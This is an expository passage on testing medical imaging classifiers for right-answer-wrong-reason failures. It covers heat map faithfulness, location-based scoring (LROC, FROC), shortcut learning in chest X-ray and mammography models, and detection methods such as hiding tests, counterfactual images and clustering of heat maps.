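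Deletion tests check faithfulness more directly. Researchers remove the most highlighted patches first and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. Poolpol and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on how they remove the patches. They tested a breast MRI classifier and averaged its confidence as patches were removed, so a lower score meant a more faithful map. When they painted patches black, removing them in random order scored 0.355, and the heat map methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead cut patches out of the transformer's internal calculation, random order scored 0.512 and Grad-CAM 0.336. Black squares probably make a scan so unlike the training images that confidence collapses whichever patches they cover. The three-class classifier was right in only 57% of test cases, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models. Painting over patches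 can cause the same problem elsewhere, which is a reason for some caution about the masked retinal scan too.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested the map and the model separately on 1,345 mammogram views with malignant lesions. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense breasts. Yet in 94% to 99% of views, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the model's score more than removing the least highlighted ones. Many maps must therefore have missed the cancer while still marking pixels that the model used. Pixel removal is a weak test of faithfulness, but the result suggests that a misplaced map often reflects something about the model.

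To test the classifiers, Jaheen filled in each lesion with the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in score with the drop from filling in areas of the same size elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts. Grad-CAM maps from networks with random weights showed no difference between dense and non-dense breasts. Both results suggest that the classifiers were partly responsible for the worse maps for dense breasts. Lesion type also explained much of the gap, because calcifications are harder to locate and were more common in dense breasts.

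### What a map of one image leaves out

Even a faithful heat map is limited, as Räz and Beisbart explain in their reply to Sullivan, who thinks such maps help researchers establish whether a model is suitable. A gradient map gives only a linear approximation of how the score would respond to tiny changes in one image. A very similar image may have a very different map, so drawing conclusions about the whole model could require a huge number of maps. Räz and Beisbart accept that heat maps can expose a shortcut, but a map that looks right does not guarantee that the model is good.

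An invented classifier shows how a gradient map can look convincing while hiding a bad reason. Its pneumonia score is max(*p*, *m*), where *p* is the strength of a white patch in the lung and *m* is the strength of a portable machine's marker. For a patient with *p* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.8, the score is 0.9. Small changes in the patch affect the score but small changes in the marker don't, so the gradient map highlights only the patch. Without the patch, though, the marker would keep the score at 0.8, and the system would still answer "pneumonia" at a threshold of 0.5.

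Larger changes do not always solve the problem. Hiding the marker alone leaves the score at 0.9, so a map made by hiding one area at a time would also fail to show it. SHAP, which averages over different combinations of hidden features, would give the patch 0.5 and the marker 0.4. Räz and Beisbart's objection therefore applies most directly to gradient maps, but a SHAP map also describes only one patient's X-ray.

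## Why does a good accuracy score not reveal the problem?

An accuracy test often fails to expose a model that relies on bad reasons, even though it covers hundreds or thousands of patients, while a heat map describes only one patient's scan. This is partly because the usual scoring ignores location and partly because the test images tend to contain the same shortcuts as the training images.

### Full credit for the wrong place

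Suppose a hospital has 200 scans, 100 healthy and 100 with a single lesion. One of its scanners prints a tag in the corner of every image it takes, and doctors send most of the patients they already suspect of disease to that scanner. The tag appears on 90 of the diseased scans and 10 of the healthy ones. A model learns to answer "disease" whenever the tag is present. It also has to point to the quarter of the image that contains the lesion, but it has learned nothing about lesions, so it picks a quarter at random.

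The model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of its 90 true positives, an average of 90 × ¼ = 22.5 have explanations that point to the correct quarter. The other 67.5 are explainability failures unless an expert finds a reason to excuse them, so the EFR is 75%.

Now suppose another model detects the lesions themselves. It also flags 90 diseased scans and 10 healthy ones, and points to the right quarter every time it flags a lesion. The two models have the same counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so they have the same sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUC (0.90 for both). A larger test would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish the models.

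Case-level scoring is reasonable for some diseases. *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of an online book by the medical physicist Dev Chakraborty, gives the example of diffuse interstitial lung disease, which spreads through the lungs and has no single location. But a surgeon removing a tumour needs to know where it is.

*MIDRC-MetricTree* (Drukker, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a decision tree that recommends metrics according to a system's task and output. It recommends location-based metrics for systems that output locations with ratings, but a system that outputs no location gets much the same assessment as a classifier. Developers who add a heat map to such a system could follow this advice and never check whether the map is in the right place.

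### How radiology handled the problem in human readers

Radiologists can also correctly judge that a patient has a lesion but mistake its location. Starr, Metz and colleagues (1975) pointed out in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images* that conventional ROC analysis gives an observer credit for calling a film "positive" if there is a signal anywhere in it. The measured true-positive rate can change if the observer also has to identify the right location.

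Three years later, Bunch and colleagues described how two mistakes can cancel out. A radiologist overlooks the cancer on a mammogram but mistakes normal tissue for cancer, and so calls the mammogram abnormal. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* (Chakraborty, 2013) explains that ROC analysis scores this image as a perfect true positive, and that ROC studies lose statistical power as a result. Experts get most of their true positives by finding the lesion, while beginners get more of theirs by luck, so a study that counts lucky true positives the same as real finds needs more readers and cases to tell the two groups apart.

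The localisation ROC (LROC) curve fixes this by also scoring location. For each image, the reader rates how likely it is to contain a lesion, then marks the single most suspicious spot, even if the image looks normal. The horizontal axis, as in an ordinary ROC curve, is the share of healthy images rated above the threshold. The vertical axis is the share of diseased images that are both rated above the threshold and marked close enough to the lesion, so a correct diagnosis with the wrong location doesn't count. An LROC curve ends at the share of lesions the reader located correctly, whereas an ordinary ROC curve always ends at 100% sensitivity because the lowest threshold flags every image.

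*Unified measurement of observer performance in detecting and localizing target objects* (Swensson, 1996) related the two curves through a model with three assumptions. The reader's rating and choice of location both depend on the most suspicious finding in the image. The reader locates the lesion correctly only when the lesion is that finding. The presence of a lesion doesn't change how suspicious normal tissue looks.

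If suspicion also varies independently between findings, these assumptions give a simple formula. For one diseased image and one healthy image, let *T* be how suspicious the lesion looks, *N*₁ how suspicious the most suspicious normal spot in the diseased image looks, and *N*₂ the same measure for the most suspicious spot in the healthy image.

1. The area under the LROC curve, *L*, is the probability that *T* is the largest of the three.
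2. When *T* is not the largest, *N*₁ and *N*₂ are equally likely to be, so each is the largest with probability (1 − *L*)/2.
3. If *N*₁ is the largest, the reader correctly gives the diseased image the higher rating but marks the wrong spot. ROC analysis counts this lucky hit as a success.
4. ROC analysis counts an error only if *N*₂ is the largest, so AUC = 1 − (1 − *L*)/2 = (1 + *L*)/2.

For a reader with an AUC of 0.90, the formula gives an LROC area of 0.80, and lucky hits make up the remaining 0.10. A high AUC is decent evidence that such a reader localises well.

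The formula fails for the model that reads the scanner tag. Its AUC is also 0.90, but if it guesses a quarter of the image on the unflagged scans too, its LROC area is only about 0.23. The formula assumes that the rating and the location depend on the same finding, but this model's rating comes from the tag and its location from chance. The same could happen with a real classifier whose score depends on a hospital's marker while its heat map highlights something else. Researchers therefore have to score the locations, because a high AUC doesn't show that such a system locates disease well.

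LROC allows only one mark per image, which is awkward when a patient has several lesions. In a free-response study, the reader marks every region that seems suspicious enough to report and rates each one. The method began in hearing research in 1961, when Egan and colleagues asked listeners to press a button whenever they heard a brief tone against background noise, without telling them how many tones to expect. Bunch and colleagues ran the first free-response experiment with images.

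The free-response ROC (FROC) curve plots the fraction of all lesions that were correctly marked against the average number of marks per image that are not near any lesion, which can exceed 1. Without this second measure, a reader could score perfectly by covering every image with marks. Venugopal and colleagues tested a pneumonia detector that drew extra boxes on healthy lung. Their matching rules ignored these boxes, but FROC analysis would have penalised them.

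The table applies the three methods to the invented models.

| Measure | Model that reads the tag | Model that finds lesions |
|---|---|---|
| ROC: diseased scans flagged | 90% | 90% |
| ROC and LROC: healthy scans flagged | 10% | 10% |
| LROC: diseased scans flagged and correctly located | 22.5% | 90% |
| FROC: lesions correctly marked | 22.5% | 90% |
| FROC: wrong marks per scan | 0.39 | 0.05 |

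A lucky hit costs the most in FROC analysis, because it counts both as a missed lesion and as a wrong mark.

Both methods need a rule for how close a mark must be to count as correct. For a round nodule 10 mm across, Chakraborty's chapter suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of its centre. It treats closeness as a clinical question, advises against a rigid rule, and suggests having an independent radiologist settle doubtful marks. Researchers comparing two systems also need to be about equally strict with both, or the comparison will favour the system with the looser rule.

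Location scoring corresponds only to Venugopal and colleagues' first test. It gives no credit for marking a different area that an expert could justify, and it can't show whether the model used the marked area to reach its diagnosis.

### Shortcuts that appear in both the training and the test images

In the early 1900s, German audiences watched a horse called Clever Hans do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated and concluded in 1904 that there was no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He had been reacting to small movements that questioners unknowingly made as his taps approached the right number.

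Machine-learning researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that give correct answers by relying on an irrelevant cue. Hans was a horse that seemed to add but was reacting to his questioner's body language, so asking him more questions with the questioner in view would only have strengthened the case that he could add. A held-out test set has the same weakness if it comes from the same collection as the training images, because any irrelevant cue in that collection is in both sets. Testing on held-out images shows whether a model has merely memorised its training images, but not whether the pattern it learned has anything to do with disease.

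#### COVID-19 X-rays

For example, DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 networks using the design of several published systems, which took their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and their other X-rays from another. In the first dataset, the positive images came from an online repository that collected pictures from publications and websites, and nearly all of the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, could therefore help a network predict the diagnosis.

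The AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same dataset but 0.76 on a second dataset, from a region of Spain. The group then trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the images came from one region. These networks had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images but 0.70 on the first dataset. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from separate collections. Images taken from front to back, the usual view for patients too ill to stand, made up 58% of the positives and about 5% of the negatives.

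A lower score elsewhere can have other causes, and the group checked some of them. Simpler networks lost as much performance as complex ones. The drop also remained when the group counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so infected patients whose lungs looked normal weren't the only cause.

The most direct evidence came when DeGrave and colleagues edited the images, swapping side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This was equivalent to getting Hans to give wrong answers by deliberately making the telltale movements, which critics have pointed out Pfungst never did. In the positive image, the swap cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280, significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. The remaining odds were still about 79 to 1 in favour of COVID-19, so the marker was only part of what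 the network used.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) raised the same concern using 655 COVID-19 X-rays and 1,069 pre-pandemic pneumonia X-rays. In *Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics*, Thomas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) cite a review that found a methodological flaw in each of 62 COVID-19 imaging studies, although the flaws included incomplete reporting and missing validation as well as biased data.

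#### Pneumonia at different hospitals

In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues used, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, so a network can rank patients fairly well just by recognising where the X-ray was taken. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

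A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Metal side markers helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the markers would not have removed the shortcut.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. They tested each network on held-out patients from the same two hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana.

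| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The balanced network had the lowest AUC at the original hospitals and the highest in Indiana. A developer who chose among the five networks by their AUC at the original hospitals would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The exact Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Still, AUC was significantly higher at the original hospitals than in Indiana for all four unbalanced networks, but not for the balanced one.

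#### Chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of the chest tube shortcut described earlier. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on NIH X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest tube. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a chest tube, and 80% did.

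The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, but an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening.

"Hidden stratification" is the group's term for important subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. It can occur without any shortcut. A hip fracture network in the same paper detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. The drain result could also have arisen without a shortcut, for instance if patients with drains tend to have larger pneumothoraces. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes it less likely that this fully explains the result. In both of the X-ray collections it examined, models were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present,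 even in patients labelled as not having a pneumothorax.

#### Averages in newer systems

Average accuracy can still be misleading for vision-language models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medically adapted models on chest X-rays and found that performance could collapse on particular findings without this being visible in the overall accuracy. The labels in its main collection came from reports, and some images taken after treatment were labeled positive, so the study repeated its main result on X-rays where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax. The result is better evidence that overall scores can hide failures than that models rely on shortcuts, since a model can fail on a finding for many reasons.

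Reporting accuracy by subgroup helps only if someone has recorded the subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that breaking results down by recorded attributes such as age or sex will miss failures that depend on properties of the image signal. Hospital records don't usually include these properties. The chest drains were also unrecorded until the radiologist labelled them by hand.

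### Why equally accurate models can rely on different features

Suppose that every diseased scan in a collection has both a white patch and a scanner tag, and no healthy scan has either. Let *p* be 1 if the patch is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *m* be the same for the tag. A model could compute its score as

score = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*m*

where the weight *w* is anything from 0 to 1. Since *p* and *m* are always equal in this collection, every choice of *w* gives diseased scans a score of 1 and healthy scans a score of 0. The training loss is the same for all of them and so is the test accuracy, so neither can show which model a developer has.

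At a new hospital without tags, *m* is always 0 and a diseased scan scores *w*. With a threshold of 0.5, a model with *w* = 0.9 still detects every case, but a model with *w* = 0.2 misses every case.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Networks have millions of weights, and details that developers usually consider unimportant can affect which model they get. One such detail is the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. The group trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracy was very similar on the usual test images but varied more on images from a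 type of camera absent from the training data.

Underspecification makes it risky to apply conclusions about one trained network to another. If a hospital retrains a classifier with the same code and data and gets the same AUC, the new version may still depend on different features, so heat maps checked on the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Underspecification doesn't mean that every network depends on a shortcut. The balanced pneumonia network, for example, did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. But the held-out score alone isn't enough to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

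### What testing at another hospital catches

External testing reveals a shortcut when the link between the shortcut and the disease is different at the new hospital. It exposed the COVID-19 networks because the style of side markers no longer matched the diagnosis. It would also expose the invented tag model at any hospital that doesn't print tags.

The size of a drop between internal and external scores is hard to interpret. Zech and colleagues note that a model can score better externally than internally, for example if the original labels were noisy and doctors chose clear-cut cases for the new test. Better labels could therefore hide the loss of accuracy caused by a shortcut. A small external test can also fail to detect a real drop. The network trained only on NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.750 internally and 0.725 in Indiana. The difference was not significant, but the Indiana test had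 only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence interval ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with chest drains and use portable machines for their sickest patients. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a patient's sex from an X-ray. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both hospitals, the network could use sex to improve its score at both without detecting any sign of infection. Such shortcuts may account for part of the 0.76 that remained in their external test.

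A model intended for only one hospital may still need external testing, because it can learn shortcuts from differences between departments. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from its emergency department ones without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia. If the hospital later replaced its machines, that shortcut could start to produce errors.

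External tests also usually score only the diagnosis in each case, so they too count a correct diagnosis reached for the wrong reason as a success. A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains could keep a high AUC at many hospitals if most of the test patients with a pneumothorax had a drain. Scoring patients without drains separately would reveal the problem, but testers would first have to suspect that the model relies on drains.

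## How can failures be detected in systems that read images?

Testers can look for explainability failures by examining the explanation or by experimenting on the image. Comparing a heat map with a radiologist's outline takes little work once the outlines exist. Editing the image takes more work but gives better evidence of what the model used.

### Measuring overlap with an expert's outline

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the model's region and the expert's region, divided by the total area the two regions cover. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. Both range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions).

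Suppose a lesion fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the system draws a box of 200 by 200 pixels around it. The two squares share 10,000 pixels and together cover 40,000, so the IoU is 0.25. The Dice coefficient is 20,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4. The box fails a threshold of 0.5 on either measure, but it passes an enclosure rule like the one Venugopal and colleagues used, which counts a box that surrounds the lesion as a perfect match. A square box around this lesion could be at most about 141 pixels wide and still reach an IoU of 0.5.

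Dice = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so a Dice coefficient of 0.5 is equivalent to an IoU of 0.33. A requirement of "an overlap of 0.5" is therefore stricter if overlap is measured by IoU. The same error in pixels also lowers both measures more for small lesions. An extra margin of 10 pixels on every side lowers the IoU to 0.69 for a lesion 100 pixels wide, but to 0.25 for one 20 pixels wide.

Heat maps have no edges, so testers must first choose a brightness above which a pixel counts as marked. They can avoid this choice by checking only whether the brightest point falls inside the outline, a test known as the pointing game. The share of images that pass is the hit rate. The pointing game and IoU can give conflicting results. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) includes a heat map for fluid around the lung that had an IoU of 0.078, although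 its brightest point was inside the outline.

All of these measures need outlines or boxes, which many image collections lack. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes a tuberculosis model for screening immigrants and refugees. The model's developers had no boxes and could only look through a small selection of heat maps.

### How heat maps score on chest X-rays and other scans

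Researchers seldom take these measurements. According to a survey cited in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, 179 radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured the quality of the explanation.

Arun and colleagues scored eight heat map methods pixel by pixel on X-rays with pneumothoraces outlined or pneumonia boxed. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion's pixels that the map marks. Plotting precision against recall as the brightness cutoff for counting a pixel as marked falls gives a curve. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect map.

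| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average lesion position, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the lesion | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row is the baseline mentioned earlier, which uses no classifier. A pneumonia score of 0.46 is less impressive than it may look, because a map that ignores the patient's X-ray can achieve it. XRAI was the only method that significantly beat this baseline for pneumothorax. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did about as well as the baseline, and the other four methods did worse.

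The networks in the last row had an advantage because they learned from outlines or boxes. Even so, the comparison supports Arun and colleagues' advice to use a model trained to locate disease if the hospital wants to know where the disease is.

They also trained the same network design twice and compared the two sets of maps, using a similarity index that gives identical images a score of 1. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64, while two networks trained to outline the lesion scored 0.98. The maps may differ partly because retraining can change which features a network uses.

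Saporta and colleagues added a comparison with people to their test of seven heat map methods on ten findings. Outlines by two radiologists served as the reference. Three other radiologists, who knew which findings were present, drew their own outlines and chose the most representative point for each finding. The best combination, Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 network, did about a quarter worse than the three radiologists on IoU and 29% worse on hit rate, averaged across the findings. The comparison covered only findings that the network had correctly detected, so it measures much the same thing as the first test behind the EFR.

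The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the heat maps' hit rate was 66% below the radiologists'. The maps generally did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.969 but a hit rate of 36%, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. Coarse maps probably explain some of these misses. Stretching a 14 by 14 grid over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide makes each cell about 143 pixels across, so the brightest point can easily miss a thin tube even if the network detected it.

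People aren't a perfect standard either. The radiologists' highest average IoU with the reference outlines was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. For consolidation, Grad-CAM had a 56% higher IoU than the radiologists, although it wasn't significantly better on hit rate.

In the same study, the heat maps overlapped the reference better when the network was more confident, and the study suggests that maps may be safer to use for confident positive answers. The correlation was weak (0.285 across all findings). It also included wrong answers, which tend to overlap poorly however good the map is, so it is limited evidence about explanations for correct answers.

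Results for other kinds of scan are no better. A mammography study cited in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* found hit rates of 41% for Grad-CAM and 30% and 35% for two of its variants. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. The maps highlighted the correct slice in 37 cases and the core of the lesion in none.

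Saliency maps that match medical criteria on one hospital's images may not match them on another's. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined networks that detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the retina. On the team's own photographs of glaucoma, most maps highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, in line with medical criteria. On photographs from other sources, the maps no longer matched these criteria, even when accuracy fell only slightly.

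### Asking experts about the mismatches

When a mark falls outside the outline, someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether it still supports the diagnosis, as in the second test of Venugopal and colleagues. The reviewer never sees cases where the map covers the lesion but the model based its diagnosis on something else.

One reviewer's verdicts are hard to interpret without knowing whether another would agree. Suppose two radiologists review 40 mismatches. Both reject 28 of the explanations, both accept 4, and they disagree about 8. They agree on 80% of cases, but each rejected 32 of the 40, so they would often agree by chance. Two people who independently rejected 80% of cases would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

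κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this agreement is fairly weak. The disagreement also affects the failure count. If the system had 200 true positives, the EFR would be 14% when a failure requires both radiologists to reject the explanation, and 18% when one rejection is enough.

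Testers could gauge how lenient reviewers are by secretly mixing in heat maps made for other patients. A radiologist who finds a medical reason for half of these decoys will probably excuse many bad explanations too.

### Hiding part of the image

An intervention test changes part of the image and measures how the answer changes. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives a pneumothorax score of 0.92 to an X-ray that shows both a pneumothorax and a chest drain. Painting normal lung over the pneumothorax lowers the score only to 0.88, but removing the drain instead lowers it to 0.35. The classifier therefore mostly used the drain, even if its heat map highlights the pneumothorax.

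The reverse test hides everything except the lesion. If the answer stays the same, the lesion was enough to produce it. If the answer changes, the model may have relied on a shortcut in the hidden area, or it may have needed legitimate context there. For example, judging whether a heart is enlarged requires seeing the width of the chest.

Hiding the lesion can also reveal a backup shortcut. In the hypothetical classifier that used either a white patch or a portable machine's marker, hiding only the marker had no effect. Hiding only the patch would expose the shortcut, because the system would still output "pneumonia" with no visible sign of the disease.

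Repeating the test can also reveal backup evidence. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* describes a method for grading diabetic eye disease that makes a heat map, fills in the brightest areas with plausible retina, and makes a new map of the edited image. It repeats these steps until the answer changes or it reaches a limit. This found abnormalities that a single map had missed.

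Adding a suspected shortcut to an image is often easier than hiding a lesion. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier of ordinary photographs whose heat maps for horses were brightest over a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" answer, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag hardly affected a neural network trained on the same photographs.

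These edits can mislead if the edited image looks unnatural or if the hidden area held more than one kind of evidence. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that an irrelevant object may overlap the lesion, so hiding the object also removes real signs of disease. A difference in brightness or colour between scanners has no specific location, so it cannot be covered. Testers should also hide areas of the same size elsewhere in the image, as Jaheen did with mammograms, to learn how much any edit of that size affects the model's output.

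Insertion and deletion scores test a heat map by hiding and restoring parts of the image. The deletion score is the model's average confidence as a program removes pixels, starting with the most highlighted, as in the tests by Poolpol and colleagues. The insertion score is the model's average confidence as the program restores the pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should have a high insertion score. Neither score uses a radiologist's outline, so neither can show whether the highlighted pixels are medically relevant.

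*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) used these scores and four other measures to compare 11 methods on ten collections of medical images. With a ResNet-50 network, SmoothGrad had the best average rank for retinal cross-sections, plain gradients for tissue slides, and hiding one square at a time for skin lesions. Grad-CAM did not come first on any of the ten. A developer therefore can't choose a method just because it did well on another kind of image.

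The breast ultrasound scores are odd because, for six of the 11 methods, the classifier was more confident on average while the program was removing the highlighted pixels than while it was restoring them. With plain gradients, for instance, the average was 0.915 during removal and 0.855 during restoration. The maps may be bad, or the classifier may respond strangely to half-empty images, but these scores don't show which.

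### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* suggests that the counterfactual for a mammogram that a model classifies as high-risk might show a smaller or smoother lesion. An image-generating program makes the counterfactual by editing the scan until the model's answer changes, while changing the rest of the scan as little as possible.

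Unlike a hiding test, this method doesn't require the tester to choose an area in advance. It can also show changes in size, texture or brightness, which a heat map can't. If the edited mammogram has the same lesion but a different scanner label, the tester has found a likely shortcut.

The generator's edits can also be misleading. If every cancer image in its training data had a certain label, the generator may add or remove that label even when it doesn't affect the classifier's answer. Testers can check this by making only that change to the original scan and running the classifier again. The generator also has to be limited to realistic edits, because changes too small for people to see can flip some networks' answers.

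### Searching many heat maps for a shared pattern

A radiologist who sees one heat map over the corner of a scan may dismiss it as noise. Five hundred maps with the same bright corner would be much harder to ignore, but few people will look through that many. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis to do most of the searching:

1. Make a heat map for every image in one class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score.
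2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Use the clustering results to judge how many groups are clearly separate, then have a person inspect examples from each.

For the horse photographs, this produced four groups. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and the source tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

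The method also revealed that the neural network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from plain blue padding. Software had added this padding to the edges of the photographs because the network needed square inputs. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes. When they changed how the software padded the pictures, the network's output changed considerably.

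Pahde and colleagues applied the idea to photographs of skin, images from inside the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. Clustering heat maps found a black circle that the team had added around some melanomas, because it was always in the same place. It missed rulers, which doctors often photograph beside suspicious moles, because they appeared at different positions and angles and their heat maps didn't look alike. The rulers formed a group when the team instead clustered images by the importance of the network's internal features, since a feature that detects rulers can respond to one anywhere in the picture.

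Grouping the network's internal features didn't always work better than clustering the heat maps. An artificial increase in brightness on chest X-rays was hard to see with the first method but easy to find with the second. A very common shortcut can also escape notice. If a classifier used the same timestamp in nearly every diseased image, the timestamp group would look like its normal behaviour rather than an exception.

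Clustering can be used without outlines or a suspected shortcut, but an expert must interpret the groups because an unusual one may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease. Once the expert has identified a shortcut, Pahde and colleagues can search for more examples. For example, they find a direction *h* in the network's internal values that separates images with a ruler from images without one. They then rank the remaining images by the score *h* · *a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the list of internal values for image *x*, for a person to check. This method found rulers and pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

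### Can heat maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known shortcuts to test whether such failures could be detected. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate age group. The other artificial shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

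The researchers confirmed that a network used a shortcut by adding the shortcut to images the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of those images switched to the shortcut's class, the network counted as relying on it. For a network to count as sound, fewer than 10% could switch.

When the researchers knew about the tag and made heat maps of images containing it, the maps usually highlighted it. On images without the tag, the maps gave no useful warning. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

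The maps also produced false alarms by highlighting the tag when the network ignored it. The study scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.49 for networks that used the tag and 0.48 for networks that didn't, so a tester could hardly have used its maps to tell whether a network relied on the tag.

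Two hundred people in the study then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. For the classifier with a shortcut, people who saw no explanation gave a median rating of 4, with or without a warning. SmoothGrad heat maps lowered this to 3 in both groups, so unwarned people became somewhat more cautious but did not reject the model. The only lower median was 2, from people who had received a warning and saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and the task was not medical, so radiologists might respond differently.

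Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity measure in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In their test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965, compared with 1 for ideal maps. This makes the near-tie on knee X-rays less conclusive, because the measure may have missed real differences.

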